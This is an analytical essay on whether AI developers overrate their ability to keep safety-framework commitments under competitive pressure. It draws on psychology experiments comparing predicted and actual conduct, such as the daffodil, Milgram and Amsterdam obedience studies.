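# Why AI developers may overrate their own resistance to safety failures under pressure

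## What it means to overrate one's own conduct

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them have published promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Typically, the developer promises to test each new model for certain abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and to delay or withhold any model that has them until adequate protections exist. Such a promise is easy to keep while the models are harmless, but much harder when a test finds a dangerous ability just as a rival is about to release a better model. Competitive pressure here means the money, position or influence that a developer loses by being more careful than its rivals.

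Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer will keep its word under pressure, and the developer may not know either. People who make a promise in calm conditions have to guess how they will act under pressure they haven't yet faced, and they can be sincere and still guess too favourably. The leaders who made a company's promise may also no longer be in charge when it has to be kept.

The accuracy of these guesses matters because much current policy relies on voluntary restraint. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the pact makes self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures. If the signatories overrate their ability to keep their commitments under pressure,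 a government that believes them will make the same mistake and see less reason to adopt stronger safeguards.

### Safety frameworks and conditional commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). That December, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described protections for released models, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Eight set conditions for halting development, so a third had no provision for stopping work on a model that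 was becoming dangerous.

Parts of this have since become law. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. But the developer still describes its own danger thresholds, and some promises go beyond what any statute requires. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet its legal duties, it said that the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices the law doesn't require. Whether OpenAI keeps to those practices depends on its own resolve and whatever embarrassment a breach would cause.

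Most frameworks work through conditional commitments, pledges of the form "if the model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or delay". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, details one example, in which the "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The condition is met if the model's coaching gives such a person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent.

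The "then" covers both release and storage. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make it up. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

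That is strict on paper, but applying it takes a lot of judgement. Nobody can hand novices the model to see whether they produce a weapon, so developers mostly use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, and somebody at the company has to decide. The Carnegie primer recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the model is getting close to the threshold, but somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

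Some pledges also make exceptions for competitive pressure. The same primer suggests that early voluntary commitments contain "escape clauses", which release a developer from its pledge if a rival that isn't following the same rules is about to build more capable models. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its revised framework allowed it to consider releasing a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). A developer with such a clause can release a dangerous model without violating its own framework.

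### How conduct can fall short

Most people picture a safety failure as a company releasing a model after it fails a test and before the safeguards are ready. Outsiders would easily recognize that failure if they saw the test result. A developer can also avoid a bad result by skipping the test, or by running it too late or too carelessly to find anything. Careless testing is a real worry because a model may show an ability only after skilled people have worked to draw it out, and only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included an intention to do that work. Or the developer can run the test properly and then weaken the safeguards to keep the release date, for example by launching a filter with known holes or postponing a security upgrade to the next quarter.

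A developer can also rewrite the rule before it binds. All twelve frameworks allow for revision, which is reasonable because the science of testing models is young and some early rules were bound to be bad. But it can be hard to tell from the text whether a revision corrects a bad rule or avoids a burdensome one. In July 2026 expert reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic had dropped its commitment that February. If a rule is vague, the developer hardly needs to rewrite it and can interpret it generously instead. Frameworks "have weak teeth", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits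 or a clear statement of who decides.

A developer can rewrite its framework without breaking any rule, which makes its predictions about its own conduct hard to check. The prediction "We will follow our framework" can come true every time if the framework keeps changing. A prediction is worth checking only if it refers to the framework as it stood on the day the prediction was made.

Developers do sometimes choose caution despite competitive pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The framework had committed the company to pausing at that level, and this was the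 first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It is hard to say how much the commitment contributed, because a serious security incident at the company had come shortly before. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model until at least January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. It remains to be checked whether developers know how often they will show such restraint.

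### Forecasts of oneself and of others

A self-forecast is a prediction by a person or organization of its own future conduct. A peer forecast is a prediction of what others in the same situation will do. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a self-forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After writing that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, he added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). He gave no probability, and only the company's leaders could tell whether their belief had changed, but the sentence plainly predicts that Anthropic would stop even if doing so caused it enormous harm. A published pledge usually implies a self-forecast too, since most companies would not advertise a promise they expected to break.

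*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes two ways such forecasts can go wrong. One is overestimation, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three. A developer overestimates its conduct when it predicts that it will behave better than it then does. The other is overplacement, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. A developer overplaces its conduct when it rates itself above others by more than the facts support, so one that is more careful than its rivals, and says so, has not made this error.

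A developer can make either error without the other. Suppose every developer has a 50% chance of keeping some pledge. A developer that predicts 90% for itself and for each of its rivals overestimates itself by 40 points but does not overplace itself. If the true figure is instead 60% for every developer, one that predicts 60% for itself and 30% for its rivals is right about its own conduct but overplaces itself by 30 points. Moore and Healy argue that the errors often run in opposite directions, with people tending to overestimate their own performance on hard tasks while believing that others did better. Evidence that developers make one of these errors therefore doesn't show that they make the other.

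### Five developers and one pledge

Suppose five developers make the same pledge. Each gives itself a 90% chance of keeping it under pressure and gives every rival a 50% chance. The expected number of companies that keep the pledge is the sum of their individual chances, even if their decisions affect one another. The self-forecasts add up to 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 companies, and the rivals' forecasts add up to 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Both sets of forecasts are about the same five companies and the same pledge, so they cannot both be right.

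Any single developer may still be right, though. Suppose developer A gives itself a 90% chance of holding and each of the other four a 50% chance. It then expects 0.9 + (4 × 0.5) = 2.9 companies to hold, which is coherent. But if A is right, the other four have each overestimated themselves by 40 points, and all four have underrated A. At most one of the five can be right about everybody, because their estimates contradict each other.

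How large the errors are, and where they lie, depends on the true chances. The simplest cases are those in which all five developers are equally reliable:

| True chance for each developer | Companies expected to hold | Self-forecast too high by | Peer forecast too low by | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 40 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| 70% | 3.5 | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
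| 90% | 4.5 | 0 points | 40 points | 40 points |

The last column stays the same because five companies cannot all be more reliable than one another. If each claims a 40-point lead over the rest, they have overplaced themselves by 40 points on average, whatever happens later and even if some really are more reliable than others. Overestimation, by contrast, cannot be detected from the forecasts alone, because the developers may be right about themselves and too pessimistic about their competitors.

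A developer can rate itself above its rivals without overrating itself, because it may know itself better than it knows them. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 90% chance of holding up under pressure, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. Each knows its own type but not anyone else's. A careful developer would then reasonably put its own chance at 90% and each rival's at 50%. But an honest careless developer would put its own chance at 10%, and five developers picked at random would all be careful only about one time in 32. Better self-knowledge can therefore easily explain one or two confident developers, but it is a much weaker explanation for an industry in which every developer is confident.

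### What would show a bias

To find out whether people or companies overrate their own conduct, a researcher needs a self-forecast made in advance, a forecast of how their peers would act in the same situation, and a record of the conduct that followed. The self-forecast has to come first because nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards what a company expected of itself. The peer forecast helps to show whether forecasters misjudged the situation, and so expected too much good behaviour from everyone, or were accurate about others and too generous only about themselves. Without the record of conduct, the researcher cannot tell which forecast was wrong when the two conflict.

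Anthropic's latest delay nearly provides a forecast that could be used to test whether a developer overrates its own conduct. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The statement includes a date, and rivals could write down now how likely they think an extension is. But it doesn't include a probability or a definition of "satisfied" that anyone outside the company could apply.

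A single case would settle little, even if it were perfectly recorded. A developer that gives itself a 90% chance of keeping a pledge and then breaks it may have been well calibrated but unlucky, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. Five cases would be stronger evidence. If each developer really had a 90% chance and decided independently, the chance that two or fewer would keep their pledges would be under 1%. But their decisions aren't independent, because one company's release raises the pressure on the other four. Several broken pledges in a single race may therefore be little more evidence than one. Researchers need many separate occasions on which people predicted their own behaviour and then faced the temptation. AI developers have faced few such occasions so far, but experimenters can stage hundreds.

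## Experiments that compare what people predict with what people do

Psychologists have set up such situations for decades. They often ask one group for both forecasts and put a similar group into the real situation, because a person who has just predicted that she will give to charity may give simply to be consistent. With separate groups, however, researchers learn only how wrong the predictions were on average, not which people misjudged themselves.

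### Generosity, cooperation and voting

At Cornell University, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning ran the best-known experiments of this kind. Psychologists already knew that people, on average, rate themselves as kinder than average, which can't be accurate. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) examined whether people misjudge themselves or misjudge others. Across four studies, they found that the error came mostly from people rating themselves too generously.

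One study used the American Cancer Society's annual charity sale of daffodils. The students came from a psychology class of about 250 people, according to *science behind holier than thou* (2010). Before the sale, 83% of them predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and on average they expected 56% of their classmates to buy one. About four weeks later, 43% had bought one. Their predictions were 40 points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their classmates. If all 250 answered, chance could move the 43% figure by about six points either way, so the students probably overestimated their classmates a little too.

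*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes a similar result from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Each earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A race between AI developers can be similar, since each may gain by taking a safety shortcut that all would prefer nobody take. In the laboratory, 84% of participants said they would cooperate and they expected 64% of others to do so, but the actual rate was 61%.

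For a US presidential election, 90% of the eligible students in one class said they would vote. Other students, who saw a few facts about each of them, such as how interested they were in the election, predicted that 67% would. Turnout was 61%. (Dunning's article credits this experiment to the 2000 paper, but it probably belongs to the pair's 2006 follow-up, *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction*.)

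In one of the voting studies, students were only slightly better than their peers at predicting which students would vote. The correlation between forecast and behaviour, which would be 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones, was 0.51 for students predicting their own voting and 0.48 for peers who had only five pieces of information about them. This is a separate measure from overrating, because people can overrate themselves as a group and still know better than outsiders which of them will act as they hope.

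Students made the same error when predicting an amount of money. *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001) reports that students said they would give away about half of a $5 fee and expected others to give about $1.80. They gave $1.53 on average. The experiment was tiny, because the gifts totaled $19.89, which at $1.53 each makes only 13 students.

Epley and Dunning also let students choose between doing a long, unpleasant task themselves and leaving it to somebody else, either another student or a 10-year-old girl. Many students predicted that they would do the unpleasant task, particularly to spare the girl. Most of those who actually had the choice took the easy task instead, and they were just as likely to leave the unpleasant one to the girl as to the other student.

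People may know themselves better than some of these percentages suggest. A student who thinks she has a 55% chance of buying a daffodil will probably answer yes to a yes-or-no question. If every student were like her, all of them would say yes and about 55% would buy one, even though none had misjudged her own chances. The actual figures roughly fit this explanation. If each of the 83% who said yes had a 52% chance of buying a daffodil, and the rest had no chance, about 43% of the class would have bought one, which is the percentage that did.

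It seems unlikely that so many students were so close to undecided. The problem also doesn't arise with the gifts of money, or in a later experiment on helping, in which students put their own chance of helping at about 90% but at most half of people helped. Still, anyone who wants to know how much a developer trusts itself should ask for a probability, because "we will" can mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty.

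The voting result also doesn't fully generalize to the wider electorate. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida compared people's forecasts of whether they would vote with validated turnout for 29,403 people across three elections. Many people were wrong about whether they would vote, but the errors in each direction roughly cancelled out, so the average forecast was about right even though individual forecasts were unreliable. People's past voting predicted their turnout better than their own forecasts did.

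Errors in opposite directions can cancel out only if a fair number of people predict that they will behave worse. At Cornell, 90% had said they would vote, so at most 10% could do better than they had predicted. Developers with safety frameworks are more like the Cornell class. They have all promised to behave well, so nearly all their errors would be cases of behaving worse than they promised.

Peer forecasts also have a weakness: they depend on how the researcher asks for them. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, Critcher and Dunning told 91 Yale undergraduates about a large survey of academic honesty. Some estimated what percentage of the surveyed students had been honest, and their average answer was 48%. The others estimated how likely it was that one randomly selected student, known only by the initials LB, had been honest, and their average answer was 62%. The two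 averages should match, because a random student's chance of being honest is the share of students who are. The 14-point difference is about as large as the error in the daffodil peer forecast, so an accurate peer forecast may be accurate partly because of how the question was worded.

### Conduct under authority

Nobody pressed the Cornell students to keep their money. Experiments on obedience are closer to the situation of an employee who wants to delay a model and may have to defy a chief executive who wants it released.

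In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, had an experimenter instruct participants to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test. The shocks appeared to rise to 450 volts. The other person was an actor who received no shocks, but the participants didn't know that. In the first study, 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to the 450-volt maximum.

Milgram also described the procedure to psychiatrists, students and other adults who didn't know the result. All of them predicted that they would stop before the end, and they expected only one or two people in a hundred to go all the way. They badly misjudged other people as well as themselves.

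People may not have become less obedient since Milgram's experiments. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a review chapter, describes a partial replication in which 70% of participants continued past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who first saw somebody else refuse obeyed just as often as those who didn't.

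Milgram's participants also had a reason to think they were doing good. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) stress in *Dynamics of disobedience* that the experimenter presented the research as socially useful. An employee who believes her company's success is good for the world may find it similarly hard to refuse.

An experiment at VU University in Amsterdam replaced the electric shocks with a task closer to office work. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an earlier study in Rome, in which he and a colleague kept six people in complete isolation. He said that all six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on to avoid losing the data.

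He wanted to repeat the study on students and needed each participant to write a message persuading the friends they had just named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic, include at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the dangers. He gave the participants three minutes alone to think. Then he took them to a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee that they could use to report him anonymously. He left them alone there for seven minutes.

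Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused, and 9% reported him. Most of those who reported him had also written the message, and only five had refused.

The researchers described the same situation in detail to 138 other students. Only 4% predicted that they would obey, and almost two thirds predicted that they would report the experimenter. They were less sure about others, but only 19% thought that the average student at their university would obey.

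| Good conduct | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | Actual | Self-forecast too high by | Peer forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% | 40 points | 13 points |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% | 23 points | 3 points |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% | 29 points | 6 points |
| Refusing or reporting the experimenter | 96% | 81% | 23% | 73 points | 58 points |

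The Amsterdam students misjudged how they would act, and being nearly undecided can't explain the result. Even if everyone who predicted good conduct had only a 50% chance of it, we would expect about 48% of students to have refused or reported the experimenter, which is twice as many as did.

The Amsterdam peer forecast differs slightly from the others because the researchers asked what the average student would do, not what share of students would obey. Someone who expected 40% to obey would have answered that the average student would not. But 77% obeyed, so the correct answer was that the average student would, and four in five people got it wrong.

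This limits the usefulness of Dunning's advice, drawn from his own work, to predict your own behaviour by asking what other people would do. That would have removed most of the error at Cornell but only 15 of the 73 points in Amsterdam, because the students there had misjudged the situation as well as themselves. If the pressure on AI developers is similarly hard to imagine from outside, their forecasts of one another may also be far too favourable.

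People can underestimate their own obedience even when they can picture the situation and know how others behaved. Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, gave 414 adults online a gripping first-person account of Milgram's study and told half of them that 65% of the original participants had obeyed to the end. Participants generally predicted much less obedience than Milgram found, and they predicted more defiance from themselves than from the average person. Knowing the 65% figure did not change their predictions for themselves.

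Any one of those readers might have had good reason to ignore the figure, since 35% of Milgram's participants defied him at some point. But a large group of ordinary adults can't all be among the 35% who would defy him.

Two larger studies, with 1,617 participants in total, found a similar pattern. Participants estimated when they would stop in a Milgram-like biomedical task that led to the death of an animal. Compared with participants who didn't know about obedience research, those who did expected more obedience from other people but not from themselves. In the second study, they predicted that they would stop earlier. People who have read about Milgram may differ from others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Mazzocco and Reitler's, where the researchers decided who saw the figure.

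### When people behave better than they predict

People do not always overestimate how well they will behave. The main counterexample is *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), in which the psychologist Rimma Teper and her colleagues gave students a maths test on a computer with a supposed glitch that showed the answer if they pressed the space bar. Other students only heard about the test and predicted how much they would cheat.

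The students who took the test cheated less than the others predicted they themselves would. They also showed more physical signs of arousal, measured with sensors. The researchers concluded that people faced with a real chance to cheat have an emotional reaction that helps keep them honest, and that people who only imagine the situation leave that reaction out of their predictions.

Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad tested whether this result would replicate. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, describes their work as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers know the results. The report included two close replications of the 2011 experiment and one looser one. The first of its two experiments had 1,839 participants.

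People again cheated less than they predicted, with effect sizes of d = 0.69 and d = 0.72. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.7 means that about 69% of the time, a randomly chosen forecaster predicts more cheating than a randomly chosen test-taker commits. The error is substantial, and two replications make it unlikely to be a fluke. But a second task showed no such error, so the finding may not extend far beyond the kind of test Teper used.

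Bø and Sjåstad also tried to correct people's forecasts, with practically no effect (d = 0.01). Like Mazzocco and Reitler's result, this suggests that better information is not enough to correct people's forecasts of their own behaviour. An executive who has read this research may be no better at predicting what she will do than one who hasn't.

Even in these experiments, where people were too pessimistic about their own honesty, they expected others to cheat more than they would themselves. People rated themselves above others at Cornell, in Amsterdam and in the cheating experiments, but they did not consistently predict better conduct than they showed. For a developer, believing it is more careful than its rivals is therefore a more predictable mistake than overestimating how well it will behave.

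### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Breaking a rule may simply be different from failing to do a good deed. A student can fail to buy a daffodil by doing nothing, but to cheat she has to knowingly press a key. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* summarizes a related finding by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley that people feel morally superior more reliably when they think about immoral acts than when they think about moral ones. They believe that they would feel worse than others after behaving unethically, and that they are less capable of extreme wrongdoing. This may help explain why people expected others to cheat more than themselves, but not why they overestimated their own cheating.

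The difference between acting and failing to act doesn't explain the Amsterdam results either. Writing a misleading message to one's friends is a deliberate act, and most students did it after pausing to think. If people were generally better at resisting active wrongdoing than they expect, we would expect many more students to have refused.

Emotion has a similar problem, because a strong feeling can make a person behave better or worse than she predicted, depending on what she is afraid of. It may well have kept Teper's students honest, but many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and stammered while they carried on. A student alone with a maths test may mostly fear being a cheat, while a student with an experimenter standing over her may be more afraid of making a scene.

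That suggests authority is part of the explanation, and the largest errors do come from the experiments in which somebody in charge asked for the bad conduct. But authority can't explain every error, since nobody told the Cornell students not to buy flowers. The cleanest test would give people the same chance to cheat with and without a superior who encourages it, and compare each group's conduct with its own forecasts. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of authority from the other differences between an experiment with a maths test and one with electric shocks.

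Asking hypothetical questions could also make forecasts unreliable, because people risk nothing by saying that they would defy an imaginary experimenter or that they might peek at an answer. But this doesn't explain why the forecasts were too favourable in Amsterdam and too unfavourable in Toronto, where Teper worked. The daffodil and voting forecasts were also too favourable, even though they were about real events only weeks away.

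Some of the pattern may come from random error. If hardly anyone cheats, almost any mistaken forecast has to predict too much cheating, because nobody can cheat less than zero times. If almost everyone predicts that they will refuse an unethical order, almost any mistake has to be a prediction of too little obedience. Random errors could therefore look like bias in both cases, although they are unlikely to produce a gap of 73 points.

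Most of these results probably arise because people underestimate the pull of the default, meaning whatever happens if they do nothing special. On a maths test, the default is to be honest. During a charity drive it is to keep one's money, and in Milgram's laboratory it is to give the next shock, because the experimenter has already set the procedure going. In each case, more people followed the default than had predicted they would.

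Missed deadlines also fit this account, because they can result from work that nobody got around to. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which university students finished their theses three weeks later than their "most realistic" estimate and a week later than their worst-case estimate. A developer that promises to have a security upgrade ready by the next quarter is making the same kind of forecast, and it can miss the date without anyone deciding to break the promise.

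But the account is only an interpretation of experiments designed for different purposes, and it doesn't fit all of them. For example, neither choice in a prisoner's dilemma takes more effort than the other, but people still overestimated how often they would cooperate.

If this is roughly right, a developer's conduct under pressure should depend a lot on what its procedures make easy. When a model goes out on the planned date unless somebody objects, an employee with doubts is in the position of Milgram's participants. If a named person must first sign a statement that the safeguards work, releasing an unsafe model requires a deliberate false statement. The Amsterdam study shows that people will write such a statement if someone in authority asks them to, so the signature helps only if the person signing is reasonably free to refuse.

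### From students to executives

Almost all of these people were students or volunteers recruited online, and they had little to gain or lose. The Cornell students were deciding about a flower or a $5 fee. An AI developer may give up billions of dollars by delaying a model, so the temptation to release it is far greater. The developer may also face far worse consequences for breaking a promise, because customers, employees and regulators are watching. The experiments don't show whether the temptation or the consequences would matter more.

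Nationality also seems to affect how accurately people predict their own behavior. Dunning describes an experiment at a summer school on Mallorca, where young children predicted how many sweets they would donate to other children. A week later, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups accurately predicted what their peers would give. Findings from American students may therefore not apply equally to developers in the United States and in China.

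Executives might also be better people than the average student, or at least better at resisting pressure. To look for signs that character makes a difference, the Amsterdam researchers measured six broad personality traits, including honesty and conscientiousness, and how much each participant cared about other people's outcomes compared with their own. None of these significantly distinguished the students who obeyed from those who refused or reported the experimenter. But only 21 students refused and only 14 reported him, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result gives developers no reason to rely on having hired good people, but it doesn't show that hiring them makes no difference.

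Experience is a more promising difference. An executive who has already cancelled a profitable launch over safety has evidence about how she behaves, which a student facing her first unethical request lacks. Rogers and Aida found that past voting predicted turnout better than people's intentions did, which suggests that she should trust this evidence more than her sense of what she would do. Few executives at AI developers have much of this kind of evidence yet.

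Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. The students in Amsterdam decided alone and had about ten minutes, while a developer can take weeks, consult its security staff and lawyers, and look up a rule it wrote when it was under less pressure. OpenAI had all of these advantages when it paused training for two weeks in August 2026. Such arrangements might make a company much more reliable than its individual members, but they might also give each member a reason to think that stopping a release is somebody else's job.

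A company's forecast of its own conduct is usually public and may be partly advertising. The students in these experiments had little reason to impress anyone with their answers, so most of their errors were probably honest. When a developer says it will stop if its models become too dangerous, its leaders may be misjudging themselves, or they may privately expect to do worse than they say. The experiments are relevant only to the first possibility. Also, except in the prisoner's dilemma, no participant stood to lose anything to a less scrupulous rival.

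## Why people see pressure acting on others but not on themselves

In most of these experiments, students expected their peers to give in to temptation or authority more often than they themselves would. Psychologists have proposed several reasons. People may overlook how circumstances will affect them, or trust their current intentions too much. They may predict what they hope to do instead of what they have done before, or judge themselves by their motives and other people by their actions. More than one of these may affect the same person, but it still helps to separate them, because a developer that overlooks pressure needs a different correction from one that recognizes it but trusts its intentions too much.

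### Overlooking the situation

Emily Balcetis and David Dunning used a spilled box of jigsaw pieces to test whether people overlook the effect of circumstances on themselves. A research assistant knocked the box over in front of students who were either alone or in a group of three, and the researchers recorded who helped to pick up the pieces. People tend to help less in a group, because each person waits to see what the others do and takes their inaction as a cue. A separate set of students only learned about the situation. They estimated how likely they were to help and what percentage of other students would. Dunning gives the results:

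| | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |
| Effect of the group | none | 22 points lower | 27 points lower |

The forecasters knew that a group makes people less helpful, and they came close to guessing by how much. But they didn't apply this knowledge to themselves, so their self-forecasts went from about 40 points too high for a student alone to about 67 points too high for a student in a group. Their peer forecasts were also too high, by 22 and 27 points. They were much better at predicting how a group changes other people's behaviour than at predicting how many people would help in the first place.

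*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two companion experiments in which students in a bad mood gave 23% less money to charity and students who marked their own quizzes anonymously cheated more. People asked to predict these effects underestimated them in their peers and didn't expect them at all in themselves.

Dunning's explanation is that people think of themselves as free agents and of others as subject to constraints. Students in an earlier experiment by the psychologists Pronin and Kugler rated their own lives as less predictable than those of people close to them, which fits this explanation. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment three times with 1,031 people in total. Participants rated how predictable certain events were, such as their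 choice of university or whom they would marry. They again tended to rate their own lives as less predictable, but the effect was weaker than in the original.

In the largest replication, the difference between how people rated themselves and how they rated others disappeared when the same people gave both ratings. Chandrashekar and colleagues took this as a sign that people had neglected the comparison and corrected themselves once they made it, because people who wanted to feel special would have kept the difference even with both ratings in front of them.

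Neglect is a less convincing explanation of the jigsaw experiment, because those forecasters answered for both themselves and their peers and still predicted that they would behave far better. They may have been protecting their self-image, since leaving a mess for somebody else is more unflattering than being predictable. People may start out believing that circumstances don't affect them out of neglect, and then hold on to that belief out of vanity when their good conduct is in question.

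### Trusting present intentions

Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, has a different explanation. He argues that when people predict whether they will do something, they start from how strongly they intend to do it now and adjust too little for everything else that will affect whether they do it.

He and Connie Poon tested this by inviting students to complete an online survey that would open two weeks later. They told some students that the researcher desperately needed their help to finish her dissertation, and told others only that taking part would be helpful. They also promised some students an email reminder on the day the survey opened. According to The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, the desperate plea made students more confident that they would take part but made no difference to how many did. The reminder raised participation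 substantially, but students who knew it was coming did not anticipate how much it would help.

Koehler's team then studied students who were trying to save money during a paid work term (*Students need help to save money, but don't always know it*, 2010). The students gave themselves about an 85% chance of reaching their savings goal, and 65% said afterwards that they had reached it. Some joined a programme that made them report their progress every two weeks, which raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, although most students had expected the programme not to help them.

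The researchers offered the programme to another group of students and asked what they would pay for it out of the $8 they were receiving for the study. Most would pay no more than $1, and the most common answer was zero, even though their savings goals averaged around $5,000. Yet according to Dunning, students overestimated how much the programme would help other people, expecting a gain of 17 points.

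People might trust their intentions because they forget about obstacles, or because they remember them but play them down. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, tested both possibilities. They interviewed shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for home or garden projects. The 130 shoppers they later reached had given themselves, on average, a 92% chance of finishing within 30 days, and 75% said they had finished. The researchers also telephoned adults about projects they hadn't yet started. The 266 who answered the follow-up call had given themselves a 67% chance of finishing within three months, but only 31% had done so. Experience didn't seem to help, as people aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 percentage points and younger people by 33.

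Poon and colleagues had some participants rate the likely obstacles and competing demands on their time before making a forecast. Their forecasts were no lower than anyone else's, which suggests that people weren't unrealistic simply because they forgot about obstacles. Participants in the telephone survey rated the obstacles about as serious beforehand as they did three months later, so they hadn't played them down either.

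They erred by giving their intentions too much weight. In the telephone survey, people with stronger intentions were more likely to finish, but the difference was much smaller than they expected, so the most determined people tended to overestimate themselves the most. The hardware-store results showed the same pattern, but the effect was small enough that it could have been chance. Nearly 80% of those shoppers had rated their intentions at the maximum, which left few less determined people to compare them with.

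This doesn't fit well with the idea that people overlook their circumstances, because these participants acknowledged the obstacles and stayed confident anyway. The two findings may be about different kinds of obstacle. People don't mind admitting that they might run out of paint or have a tax return to finish, but the students in the jigsaw experiment would have had to admit that the presence of two other people could stop them from helping. If so, executives will readily admit that a safety project could run late, but will find it harder to admit that a rival's success could change what they are willing to do.

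People were also bad at predicting which obstacles they would meet. Those who expected serious obstacles were only somewhat more likely to report them later, with a correlation of 0.23 for difficulties in the project itself and 0.35 for competing demands. A forecaster who can't tell what will go wrong would probably do better to lower every forecast by the usual amount than to list more risks.

### Hopes and past records

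People also neglect their own past performance, which is some of the best evidence they have about themselves. In an experiment by Helzer and Dunning, Cornell students predicted their scores on their next exam. An anonymous peer who knew only the student's previous exam score also predicted each student's score, and the peers were more accurate. Dunning explains that students relied too heavily on the score they were aiming for, while peers relied on past achievement.

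That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the peers knew only the past score. They might have been misled just as easily if they had known how ambitious each student was. Helzer and Dunning addressed this by pairing students and rewarding them for predicting each other's scores accurately. Each student could give their partner one piece of information and ask for one in return. They tended to share the score they were hoping for, but to ask for their partner's previous score. So they knew that a past score was more useful for predicting their partner's result, but still thought their own hopes were the better guide to their own.

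Outsiders can do even better when they know the person well. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last. In another study, supervisors and colleagues predicted trainee surgeons' final surgical exam results better than the trainees did.

Few AI developers have a record of choosing between a safety pledge and a valuable release, so anyone predicting what they will do would have to rely on how they handled smaller conflicts or on what other companies did when they faced a similar choice.

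### Motives for oneself, actions for others

People can see their own motives but have to guess at everyone else's. In one experiment by Klein and Epley that Chicago Booth summarizes, participants were less likely to draw negative conclusions about character from their own unethical acts than from other people's. The difference was smaller for good deeds, so Klein and Epley describe people as feeling "less evil than thou" more than holier than others.

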